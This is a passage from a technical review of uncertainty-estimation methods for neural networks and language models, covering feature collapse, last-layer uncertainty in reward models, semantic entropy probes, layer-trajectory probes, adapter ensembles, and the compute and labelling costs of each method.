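These methods assume that unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar features, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. A network that separates cows from horses only has to keep the differences between them and can discard other information. If it discards whatever distinguishes a tractor from a cow, the tractor's features will be close to those of cows and its density will be high.

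van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show this with two clusters of points on a plane. A network trained to separate the clusters squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters ended up on top of one of them.

They trace the cause in deep kernel learning, where a network's features feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The training loss includes the log determinant of the matrix of pairwise similarities between training inputs. For two inputs with similarity $s$, ignoring noise, the determinant is $1-s^2$. It falls from 0.99 to 0.19 as $s$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the network can reduce its loss by making features more alike. The proof doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, which have a different loss, but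 that loss doesn't reward keeping irrelevant differences either.

The remedy is to require that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower bound stops different inputs from being mapped to the same features, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Researchers usually approximate these bounds with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, giving $x+g(x)$, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ multiplies any distance by at most 0.9, then $x+g(x)$ multiplies it by between 0.1 and 1.9, so two different inputs can't produce the same output.

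The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since ten such layers only ensure a factor of $0.1^{10}$. It also applies to pixel distances, which are a poor measure of how different two photographs are. The evidence for the constraint is therefore mainly experimental. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep-kernel methods on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. The AUROCs were 0.959 and 0.958 with the constraint, and 0.498 (about chance) and 0.876 without it. However, the unconstrained versions also used a different architecture, VGG-19, which has no residual connections. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of network can ruin a distance score, but not how much spectral normalisation contributes.

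Someone scoring an existing language model can't retrain it with such a constraint and has to use its hidden states as they are. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison a method that takes the Mahalanobis distance of the hidden states at every layer, averages over the answer's tokens, and trains a probe on these distances together with the answer's probability. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.71 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.75 with Llama-3.1-8B. A probe on the last token's raw hidden states reached 0.75 and 0.77. Reducing a hidden state to its distance from the training data seems to lose information about correctness, which makes sense because a language model can easily be wrong about a familiar kind of question.

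### Uncertainty about the last layer

When a network's final layer outputs a single number as a linear function of the hidden state, there is a formula for how uncertain its weights are. Reward models work this way. They are language models adapted to give an answer a numerical score for quality, and developers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use

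$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

to keep a language model from exploiting a reward model's mistakes during training. Here $e$ is the embedding, meaning the last hidden state for a question and answer, the $e_i$ are the embeddings of the reward model's training data, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ and $b$ are constants.

The formula follows from Bayesian linear regression:

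1. Assume that each observed score is $y_i = w\cdot e_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $w$ is the unknown weight vector and $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Before any data arrive, assume that each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.
2. By Bayes' rule, the log probability of $w$ given the data is, up to a constant,
$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot e_i)^2-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,w\cdot w$$
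3. This is quadratic in $w$, so the distribution is Gaussian. Collecting the quadratic terms gives $-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,w^\top M w$ with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so the covariance of $w$ is $\sigma^2M^{-1}$.
4. The prediction for a new embedding is $w\cdot e$. Its variance is $\sigma^2 e^\top M^{-1}e$, and its standard deviation is $U$ with $b=\sigma$.

Suppose the training data contain 99 embeddings equal to (1, 0) and three equal to (0, 1), and $\lambda=1$. Then $M$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. With $b=1$, a new answer at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$. The second weight is less certain because fewer examples provide information about it.

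This resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but $M$ adds up the data without subtracting a mean, so the score measures distance from the origin. An embedding of (2, 0) gets an uncertainty of 0.2, twice that of (1, 0), and (0, 0) gets 0, however unusual it is.

Zhang and colleagues derived the formula differently, from a bound on the gap between the predicted and true reward that holds with a chosen probability. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. The bound also includes a constant, which they drop because it is the same for every answer. Dropping it doesn't change the ranking of answers, but $U$ alone does not bound the error.

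The derivation's most important omission is uncertainty about the embedding $e$, which it treats as given although the network learned to compute it from limited data. Two reward models trained with different seeds would differ in both their embeddings and their final weights, and an ensemble's disagreement includes both differences. If feature collapse gives a nonsensical answer the same embedding as a good one, the two answers get the same reward and the same $U$. Zhang and colleagues argue that this matters less in language models, because embeddings learned from huge amounts of text are general, while the final weights depend only on the preference data. They cite experiments in which retraining only the final layer on cleaner data removed much of a network's reliance on misleading patterns. Those experiments show that the embeddings contained useful information, but not that they contain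 it for the odd answers a reward model scores while another model is being optimised against it.

$M$ also leaves out the labels. If people had chosen between the answers at random, $M$ would be the same, and only $b$ could reflect the noise. Another problem is that $M$ is computed as in regression, although the data are comparisons. Suppose people compared answers with embeddings (3, 1) and (3, 0). Their choice depends only on the difference, (0, 1), so it provides no information about the first weight. Yet both embeddings go into $M$, adding 18 to its first diagonal entry and 1 to its second, as if the data had mostly constrained the first weight.

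The score can also become too low as the dataset grows. In the example above, 3,000 training embeddings at (0, 1) instead of three would reduce the uncertainty there from 0.5 to 0.018. That is right if the true reward is linear in the embedding. If it isn't, more data shrinks the score even in regions where the linear model is wrong. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrate this with SNGP, which also ends in a linear model with a fixed number of features. They left a gap in the middle of the training data. With 1,000 training points, the predicted uncertainty was high inside the gap, but with a million it was as low there as among the data.

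### Semantic entropy and probes that predict it

Distances and the last-layer formula rely on assumptions about how uncertainty relates to the model's representations. A probe instead learns from labeled examples which hidden states indicate uncertainty. The obvious label is whether the model's answer was correct, but that requires reference answers. Semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning, can serve as the label when there are no reference answers.

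Imagine asking a model for the capital of Australia ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once | 0.7 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" twice | 0.2 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" once | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is $-0.7\ln0.7-0.2\ln0.2-0.1\ln0.1=0.80$. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give the higher value of 1.47, because it would count differences in phrasing as uncertainty. A second language model groups the answers automatically by checking whether two answers imply each other.

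Semantic entropy doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A model with perfect knowledge of the *Frozen* question would split its answers 0.67 to 0.33 between Elsa and Anna, for a semantic entropy of about 0.63, all of it aleatoric. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, even if that answer is wrong.

Sampling ten answers to every question is expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore do it only for the training questions, then predict the result from a single hidden state:

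1. Generate the model's most likely answer to each question and save the hidden state at one layer and one token.
2. Sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Label the entropy high or low, with a threshold that keeps the values in each group as close as possible to the group's mean.
4. Train a logistic regression, the same simple kind of probe as in *Mind the Ambiguity*, to predict the label from the hidden state.

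Each probe outputs the probability that the model's answers would vary in meaning. For short answers, the probes' AUROC at predicting the high or low label was mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, and later layers did better. For full-sentence answers, performance more often peaked in the middle layers, perhaps because the last layers deal mainly with the next word. Kossen and colleagues tested probes on the last token of the question and on the last token of the answer before the end marker. Probes on the question token were only slightly worse, so a system could decline a question before generating anything.

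One of the probe's best results was on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where its AUROC for Llama-2-7B was very high even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe was simply detecting yes-or-no questions, whose answers have little room to vary. Another test is more convincing. When they gave the same model background passages containing the answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had never been trained on questions with such passages.

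The semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers, as opposed to varied ones, about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the questions came from the training datasets. On datasets that neither kind of probe had trained on, the semantic entropy probes did better in every comparison, by 2 to 11 AUROC points across different models and answer lengths. They still did worse than semantic entropy measured by sampling. The models, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Phi-3 families, are now old, and all the questions called for short factual answers.

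Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict from hidden states than correctness because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. A correctness probe may also learn shortcuts that stop working on a new dataset, such as recognising subjects on which the model usually fails. But a probe trained to predict semantic entropy, like semantic entropy itself, cannot detect errors that the model makes consistently. During training, questions to which the model always gives the same wrong answer are labelled as low-entropy, as are questions it always gets right. Only labels based on the truth can teach a probe to distinguish the two.

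### Change across layers and tokens

Most probes use one hidden state, which is the result of many layers of computation. Several groups published methods in 2026 that use the changes in the hidden state from layer to layer. All of these methods are trained on correctness labels.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from the vectors that a language model's layers add to a running total. It uses the part of each vector that comes from the layer's feed-forward network, which researchers associate with stored facts, at the last token of a multiple-choice question. Together these contributions form a path, and eleven measurements per layer, two of them numerically identical, describe its shape. One measurement divides the length of the total displacement by the length of the path. Two steps of (1, 0) give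 1 because the path is straight, steps of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0.71, and steps of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give 0 because they cancel. Other measurements capture sharp turns, or how early the path points towards its final direction. A logistic regression with few non-zero weights combines the measurements with the probability of the chosen option.

The measure of success was the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible number of answers to keep. If two right answers rank above two wrong ones, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, and the average is 0.21. The reverse order gives 0.79. Across nine models and five datasets, the new score beat the option's probability in 41 of 45 cases. The gains were largest where that probability was a poor guide. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the average fell from 0.505 to 0.287, but for Qwen2.5-14B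 it fell only from 0.111 to 0.109. The new score also had the advantage of learning from about 8,000 labelled answers per dataset, while the option's probability used none.

A probe given all the hidden states sometimes did much better still. On a test of detecting faulty summaries with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.130 against 0.211 for the path measurements (lower is better). The path measurements are appealing because a person can interpret their weights, but those weights depend on the task. In one pair of equally confident MMLU answers, the wrong answer's path already pointed in its final direction in the early layers. On the summaries, however, earlier alignment around the middle of the network was associated with correct answers. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model and task, and found that probes applied to a new dataset only sometimes beat the option's probability.

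In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) estimate uncertainty from the differences between a model's layers. They rescale each layer's activations into positive numbers that sum to 1, then compute the KL divergence between every pair of layers. The rescaled activations aren't probabilities of anything, so the divergence only measures how much the layers differ. For a model with 32 layers, this gives a map of 1,024 numbers, compared with 4,096 in one of its hidden states. They then train a set of decision trees to predict correctness from the map.

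On the datasets they were trained on, the maps ranked errors slightly worse than ordinary probes, by 1.4 to 1.8 points of AUPRC, a ranking measure where higher is better, as with AUROC. On other datasets they were better by 1.0 to 2.9 points. Their advantage in Brier score was larger, up to 21 points on new datasets for one model. When Badash and colleagues compressed a model to 4-bit precision after training the maps and probes, the Brier score, which they define as mean squared error, was 0.63 for the maps and 0.68 for the probes. Both are worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would give. They also note that the maps can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

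Srey and colleagues extend the idea to every token of an answer. For each token, they compute two measures of how much its hidden states vary across layers. The determinant of the covariance matrix measures the overall volume of the spread. The second measures how much the states differ in direction. To compute it, they scale each layer's state to length 1, average the scaled states, and subtract the length of the average from 1. The result is 0 if all the states point the same way and 1 if they cancel out. They also compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities, then feed the sequence of all three values to a small network, along with a compressed version of the hidden states. Keeping the values for each token can show where an answer goes wrong. For example, in a sentence that wrongly placed the city of Praia in Portugal, the determinant jumped at "Portugal".

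On familiar datasets, this method was the best in their comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.795 against 0.764 for the runner-up. The results change when the training and test datasets differ. The table below shows results for the model Ministral-8B on seven question sets. The averages for familiar data, and for the two scores that need no training, are calculated from Srey and colleagues' results for each set.

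| Score | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on compressed hidden states | 0.712 | 0.494 |
| Probe on spread and token entropy | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| Probe on both | 0.733 | 0.587 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy, no training | 0.663 | 0.663 |

Srey and colleagues correctly emphasise that probes trained on the spread hold up better on a new dataset than probes trained on hidden states. But on the new dataset, every trained probe does worse than the plain average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which takes almost no extra computation. The spread probe already had that entropy as an input, so training on the wrong dataset made it worse than using that input alone. The test is harsh because each probe was trained on a single dataset, and a probe trained on many kinds of question might do better.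 Still, the result is a good reason to start with an untrained score if you can't label answers like those the model will give in use.

### Ensembles of probes

Because probes are small, researchers can train many of them for the same concept and measure how much they disagree. This combines ensemble disagreement with the use of internal representations, but disagreement among probes means something different from disagreement among full models.

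Suppose five probes estimate the chance that an answer is correct. For one answer they all give about 0.3, and for another they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is the estimate of uncertainty about the answer, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. Someone who used only the spread to decide which answers to check would skip the first one, even though all five probes rate it as probably wrong.

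The probes also need something to make them differ. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so changing the random seed produces the same probe. Training each probe on a different random sample of the labelled answers makes them differ. For a linear probe with a numerical target, the last-layer formula directly gives roughly the same spread in the probes' predictions, with the hidden states of the labelled answers in $M$. The spread will be large for a hidden state unlike any of those, and it will shrink as more labels are added.

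Because all these probes read the same network, their spread doesn't reflect what that network never learned. If the hidden states for a true and a false claim about a drug are identical, every probe will give both claims the same score, and the probes may agree closely. The spread also misses consistent errors in the labels. If the person grading the answers believed a common myth, probes trained on any large sample of the grades will learn to score it as true. Disagreement between probes at different layers or tokens is more useful because they have different information, but some positions produce worse probes, and a weak probe creates disagreement wherever it is wrong.

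Training a probe on each of several separately trained models captures some of the uncertainty that a single network leaves out. Each model arranges its hidden states differently, so the probes' weight vectors aren't comparable and one has to compare their outputs. The spread of these outputs mixes differences between the models with differences between the probes, but training several probes per model can separate the two. If two probes on one model give 0.2 and 0.4, and two on another give 0.6 and 0.8, the total variance is 0.05. Of this, 0.01 is the average variance within a model, which more labels could reduce, and 0.04 is the variance between the models' averages, 0.3 and 0.7. With only two probes per model, some of that 0.04 may still be noise from the probes. The rest reflects how differently the two models represent the question, and estimating it requires training both models.

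## What each estimate costs to build and run

Training extra models, labelling answers and generating sampled answers for a probe to learn from are one-time steps, but each query also takes computation, memory and time. The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Someone who can see only the text of the answers can sample several and compute semantic entropy from the share of answers with each meaning, or compare answers from different companies' models. Scores based on an answer's probability also require token probabilities. Probes, feature densities and the last-layer formula require hidden states, which companies that sell answers over the internet usually keep private. Training a full ensemble from scratch requires the training data.

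### A budget for an 8-billion-parameter model

A language model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), needs 16 GB of memory for its weights. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 16 billion operations. An ensemble of five full models of this size needs 80 GB for its weights.

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Five adapters with 20 million parameters each take up 0.2 GB together, so an ensemble of one base model and five adapters needs 16.2 GB. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes and uses about 8,000 operations. The last-layer formula multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which uses about 34 million operations, or 0.2% of the work of processing one token.

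The table below applies these figures to a question of 100 tokens with an answer of 50 tokens.

| Estimate | Weights in memory | Operations per query |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model alone) | 16 GB | 2.4 trillion |
| Linear probe | 16 GB | 2.4 trillion + 8,000 |
| Last-layer formula | 16.03 GB | 2.4 trillion + 34 million |
| Semantic entropy, ten sampled answers | 16 GB | 10.4 trillion |
| Five adapters on one base model | 16.2 GB | 12 trillion |
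| Five full members | 80 GB | 12 trillion |

For both ensembles, one member writes the answer and the other four process the same text to compute its probability. The adapters save memory but no computation, because a change in an early layer alters every later hidden state, so each version of the model needs its own pass. Semantic entropy uses ten samples in addition to the answer the user receives. Generating them takes 8 trillion operations if the system processes the question once and reuses the result. With an answer of 1,000 tokens, processing the question adds little, and the total rises to about ten times the computation of the model alone.

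Delay doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations. To generate a token, the processor has to fetch all the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Each fetch can serve ten answers at once, so generating ten side by side usually takes much less than ten times as long as generating one. Ensemble members can run at the same time on separate hardware, and each can process a finished answer in a single pass. A probe on the last token of the question gives its score before the model starts answering.

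The gap in one-off computation is far larger. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens takes about $4.8\times10^{22}$ operations, and a five-member ensemble needs four more such models. Generating eleven answers to each of 2,000 questions, enough to train a semantic entropy probe, takes about $2\times10^{16}$ operations. Each extra ensemble member takes about two million times as many. Few people can pay for that, so ensembles of large language models usually combine public models from different developers or share most of their weights.

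### The cost of labels

A probe takes almost no compute to run, so most of the compute goes into producing its labels. In the example above, each of the 2,000 labels takes eleven generations, one for the answer being labeled and ten to measure its semantic entropy, for a total of 22,000. Measuring semantic entropy directly takes ten extra generations per query, so the probe uses less compute overall after about 2,200 queries, although it is less accurate.

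Correctness labels can cost more if people have to provide them. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) assumes that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries. At that rate, 2,000 labels would take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A program can grade short factual answers if someone has already collected the correct answers, but it can't grade most medical advice.

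Training a probe sometimes requires labels from a larger model than the one under study. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained probes to predict how far a model's next-token probabilities were from the true ones. Because the true probabilities are unknown, they used a stronger model's predictions instead. For the Qwen family, the stronger model had 72 billion parameters, which take up 144 GB at 16 bits. That is more memory than five full members of the ensemble in the budget need, but the stronger model has to run only while the labels are being made.

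This one-off work also tends to need repeating. A new version of the model has different hidden states, so the old probe may no longer work. Semantic entropy labels need new samples, and correctness labels need new grades because the answers have changed. New kinds of question can also require new labels, because probes trained on a single dataset did badly on other datasets.

Some methods that use hidden states take a lot of computation on every query. One of them makes many small interventions on a model's activations and measures how much its answer changes. Twenty interventions require up to twenty extra passes, more than a five-member ensemble needs. If each intervention comes halfway through the network and the text stays fixed, the method can reuse the first half of the computation, which reduces the extra computation to about ten passes. If the model writes a new answer after each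 intervention, nearly all of this saving disappears.

### Fewer samples for semantic entropy

Semantic entropy requires comparing the meanings of the ten answers as well as generating them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 calls to a second model. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, so sampling fewer answers reduces the work of both generation and comparison.

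Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, do this by making better use of each sample:

1. Sample an answer, record the probability that the model gave to its exact wording, and decide which earlier answers, if any, have the same meaning.
2. Consider all possible distributions over meanings, and weight each by how well it fits the counts so far and by a prior, which expresses what one assumes before seeing any samples.
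3. Discard every distribution that gives a meaning less probability than the sampled wordings of that meaning have in total.
4. Average the entropy of the remaining distributions. Nobody knows how many meanings are possible, so repeat this for each plausible number and weight the results by how common each number was among a set of training questions.
5. Stop if the variance of the estimated entropy is low enough. Otherwise, sample another answer.

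The third step is why even one sample can be informative. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" and gives that exact wording a probability of 0.9. If there are at most three possible meanings, the entropy can't exceed 0.39, its value when the other two meanings have a probability of 0.05 each. If the wording had a probability of only 0.2, the entropy could be as high as 1.10. Counting meanings without using the probabilities gives an entropy of zero in both cases, because there is only one answer to count.

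Ciosek and colleagues tested the method with three language models and four sets of questions. On average, it needed 41% fewer samples than the standard estimators to detect wrong answers equally well. The advantage was largest with very few samples. For Llama-3.2-3B on the trivia questions, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.768 with two samples, compared with 0.699 for counting meanings. With five samples, the figures were 0.792 and 0.775.

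The method can beat other estimates of semantic entropy and still do worse than other kinds of uncertainty estimates. For Mistral-Small-24B, the largest of the three models, the method with two samples did worse on one dataset than asking the model whether its answer was true, and worse on another than using the plain probability of a single answer. With five samples, it beat both on all four datasets.

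The method also requires token probabilities and a one-time round of sampling for training. Ciosek and colleagues used 200 training questions with 100 sampled answers each, or 20,000 generations for every combination of model and dataset. Saving four generations per query would offset these after about 5,000 queries. A smaller training set might work as well.

### Ensembles that share most of their weights

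One way to build an ensemble with little extra computation is to give one network several final layers, called heads, and measure how much they disagree. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared this with ten separate networks on small processors of the kind found in phones. One small image classifier took 36.0 million multiply-add operations to process a batch of 128 images of digits. With ten heads it took 37.0 million, and ten separate classifiers took 360.5 million. On one processor, optimised code ran the ten-head version in 7.9 milliseconds and the ten separate classifiers in 81.7.

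The saving is smaller when the heads are large compared with the rest of the network. In an even smaller network that Klein used for curve fitting, ten heads tripled the number of operations. A language model's head is also large, because it produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each extra head for the 8-billion-parameter model would have about 520 million parameters and take up 1 GB. A reward model outputs a single score, so each extra head has only about 4,000 parameters.

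All the heads receive the same features, so feature collapse affects every head. The heads can also become too similar. In the method that Klein describes, a penalty during training pushes their predictions apart on unlabelled inputs that differ from the training data. Applying the penalty to the training data itself would create disagreement where the network should be confident.

Klein reproduces results from the method's original publication, in which heads trained with this penalty distinguished ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images with AUROCs from 0.954 to 0.995, depending on the inputs used for the penalty. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.939. Shared features can therefore be enough to detect unfamiliar images, at least when the penalty uses suitable examples. On the curve-fitting problem, however, the heads needed careful tuning, while separate networks worked with several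 designs and little adjustment.

Dropout requires even fewer changes to the network. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of units, which discourages the network from relying on any single one. To estimate uncertainty, one continues switching off units at random after training, runs the same input several times and measures how much the predictions vary. This requires only one trained network, but many passes per query. Klein found that dropout did worst of the three methods on the curve-fitting problem. With nearly all the settings he tried, its estimated epistemic uncertainty did not rise outside the range of the training data, where it should have been highest.

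For language models, the usual compromise is an ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to it. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536. *Soft Specialists* (2026) keeps one copy of the base model in memory and evaluates all the adapters in parallel, or in smaller groups if memory is short.

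Training an ensemble can also take little extra compute. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a method for segmenting agricultural images, saves several versions of an adapter during one training run, so training $M$ members takes about as much compute as training one. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a probability distribution over the adapter's weights and draws members from it. Training took 1.229 times as long as for one ordinary adapter and needed 1.003 times as much memory. A deep ensemble needs about three times as much memory if its members train at the same time; training them one after another would need less memory but take longer. On each query, Bayesian-LoRA can draw four members and run all of them, or run only the average adapter, which requires no extra compute but gives a prediction without a measure of disagreement.

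It is less clear how to make adapters disagree usefully. *POETS* (2026), which trains language models with adapters in the last layer, found that members disagreed more when the rank was raised from 16 to 256. They also disagreed more when each training example was given a random weight for each member, so that for a given member one example might count twice and another not at all. Random weighting resembles bagging, which made ordinary deep ensembles worse, but adapters share nearly all of their starting weights and may need another source of variety.

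### How shared training reduces disagreement

Late branching means training one model part of the way, copying it, and continuing to train each copy separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much this reduces disagreement by branching their character models at four points, from 0.5% to 62.5% of the way through training. Each copy trained on the same remaining text as its parent, but in a different order. The researchers compared the disagreement between copy and parent with that between two models trained separately from the start.

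If the members share the first fraction $f$ of their training, the share of disagreement lost is approximately

$$0.857\,f^{\,0.445}$$

The next table applies this to five members. The training cost, in units of one full run, is $f + 5(1-f)$.

| Shared fraction of training | Training cost | Disagreement lost | Disagreement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 4.6 | 31% | 69% |
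| 0.25 | 4.0 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.90 | 1.4 | 82% | 18% |

The exponent is close to one half, so disagreement falls steeply at first as the members share more of their training. Sharing a tenth of the training saves 8% of the training compute and loses nearly a third of the disagreement. Going from half to nine tenths saves far more compute and loses only another 19 percentage points of disagreement. The last row is an extrapolation, and the formula must fail at some point, because it implies that 14% of the disagreement would remain if the members shared all of their training and were therefore identical.

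The evidence comes from small models, with one parent and one separately trained comparison at each size, and the table relies on the assumption that a formula fitted to pairs also holds for five members. The pairs still lost much of their disagreement at every size, keeping only 25% to 38% of it after 62.5% shared training.

When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the same models at that point and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining text, the pairs kept less of the disagreement between separately trained models, only 9% to 18%. Raising the adapters' rank made the individual members more accurate but didn't consistently make them disagree more, and in the smallest models disagreement fell slightly. Two adapters combined also predicted text less well than a single model that had continued training all its weights, so their low disagreement didn't indicate low error.

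Adapter ensembles may disagree enough in other settings. The adapters in this experiment continued general training on web text, using a different procedure from the full models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that Mühlematter and colleagues found good diversity and calibration in adapter ensembles used for classification. But Mühlematter and colleagues compared these ensembles with fully fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, which also share most of their training. An adapter ensemble can capture much of the uncertainty about a new task while missing nearly all the uncertainty about what the base model learned.

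This problem appeared early in reward models, because developers usually fine-tune them from a pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving made up to 42 copies of one pretrained model and gave each a new random final layer. They then trained all the weights of each copy on its own random half of the examples, which were comparisons between two summaries. To measure error exactly, they trained another model on the full set of human choices, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew the ensemble's training labels from them.

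The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was 0.25 with three members and rose to only 0.36 with 42. That is better than chance, but a weak result for 42 networks. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. They did not test this with separately pretrained models, so something else about the task could be the cause. The late-branching results make their explanation more plausible, although those results come from models that predict text, not models that score summaries.

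### One larger model instead

The budget for five networks could instead go to one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that the larger network gives the same benefits, including for uncertainty. They tested ensembles of image classifiers on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, which showed the same classes but came from other collections or had blur and fog added.

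Their measure of uncertainty is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. For an ensemble's average prediction, this equals the variance among the members' predictions plus the members' average uncertainty. For example, if two members predict 0.9 / 0.1 and 0.1 / 0.9, their average prediction is 0.5 / 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 0.5. Each member has an uncertainty of 0.18, and the remaining 0.32 is the variance between them.

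As expected, the ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, average disagreement was nearly the same. Disagreement rose along with the uncertainty that each network already showed in its own output.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had the same Brier score. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, mostly on the same images. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones. They found about the same similarity when they compared two equally accurate ensembles, and when they compared two single networks. They also used up to 137 single networks to measure how performance on ordinary images predicts performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed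 the same trend and showed no extra robustness, including those that mixed architectures and those that need less compute, such as dropout.

These controls are good evidence that an ensemble's better predictions on shifted images don't come from a special benefit of disagreement, but weaker evidence that disagreement is useless as a score. Two sets of images can have the same average disagreement even if, within each set, the images with more disagreement are misclassified more often. The shifted images also contained no new classes, so the experiments don't test cases such as an animal classifier receiving a picture of a shoe. A larger network outputs only one set of probabilities, so it gives no disagreement score.

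Abe and colleagues matched the networks by accuracy, not by cost, and they acknowledge that training a single network as good as an ensemble is not always easy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare language models at equal cost. Suppose that an ensemble has $S$ members with $N$ parameters each, and the alternative is one model with $SN$ parameters trained on the same text. The two have the same total number of parameters and need about the same computation, both in training and on each query. The ensemble predicts better when

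$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{S}\Big)\,c\,N^{-\gamma} \;>\; a\,\big(1-S^{-\eta}\big)\,N^{-\eta}$$

The left side is the reduction in loss from combining the members, which is the visible part of their epistemic loss. The right side is the reduction from making one model $S$ times as large. The constants $a$ and $c$ and the exponents $\gamma$ and $\eta$ come from fits to measured losses. Both reductions shrink as models grow, but the benefit of a larger model shrinks faster because $\eta$ is greater than $\gamma$. If these trends continue, then beyond some size, combining $S$ models must reduce loss more than making one model $S$ times as large.

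That size is very uncertain. For pairs of Pythia models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide C4, where they compared pairs with single models that had the same training compute but more text, the estimate is between 20 billion and 750 billion. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the aleatoric part of the loss. Small errors in other quantities also change the threshold substantially, because the two exponents are so close. With the DataDecide exponents of 0.253 and 0.162, a 10% error in the ratio of $a$ to $c$ changes it almost threefold.

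In the measured range, most ensembles did worse than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. One pair of 371-million-parameter models had a loss of 0.5594, better than the 0.5650 of a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. But a 598-million-parameter model trained on about a quarter more text matched the pair's loss with the same training compute. These models were at different stages of their training schedules, so the comparison is only rough. Many ensembles beat the larger model on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, where their members' predictions differed more.

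At equal memory, the alternative to an ensemble of five 8-billion-parameter models is a single 40-billion-parameter model with a probe. The ensemble's disagreement score may make it preferable to a larger model that performs equally well without a probe, but adding a probe takes very little extra memory or compute. Comparing the ensemble with a probe on a single 8-billion-parameter model gives the ensemble five times as much memory.

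## Testing whether the estimate tracks error

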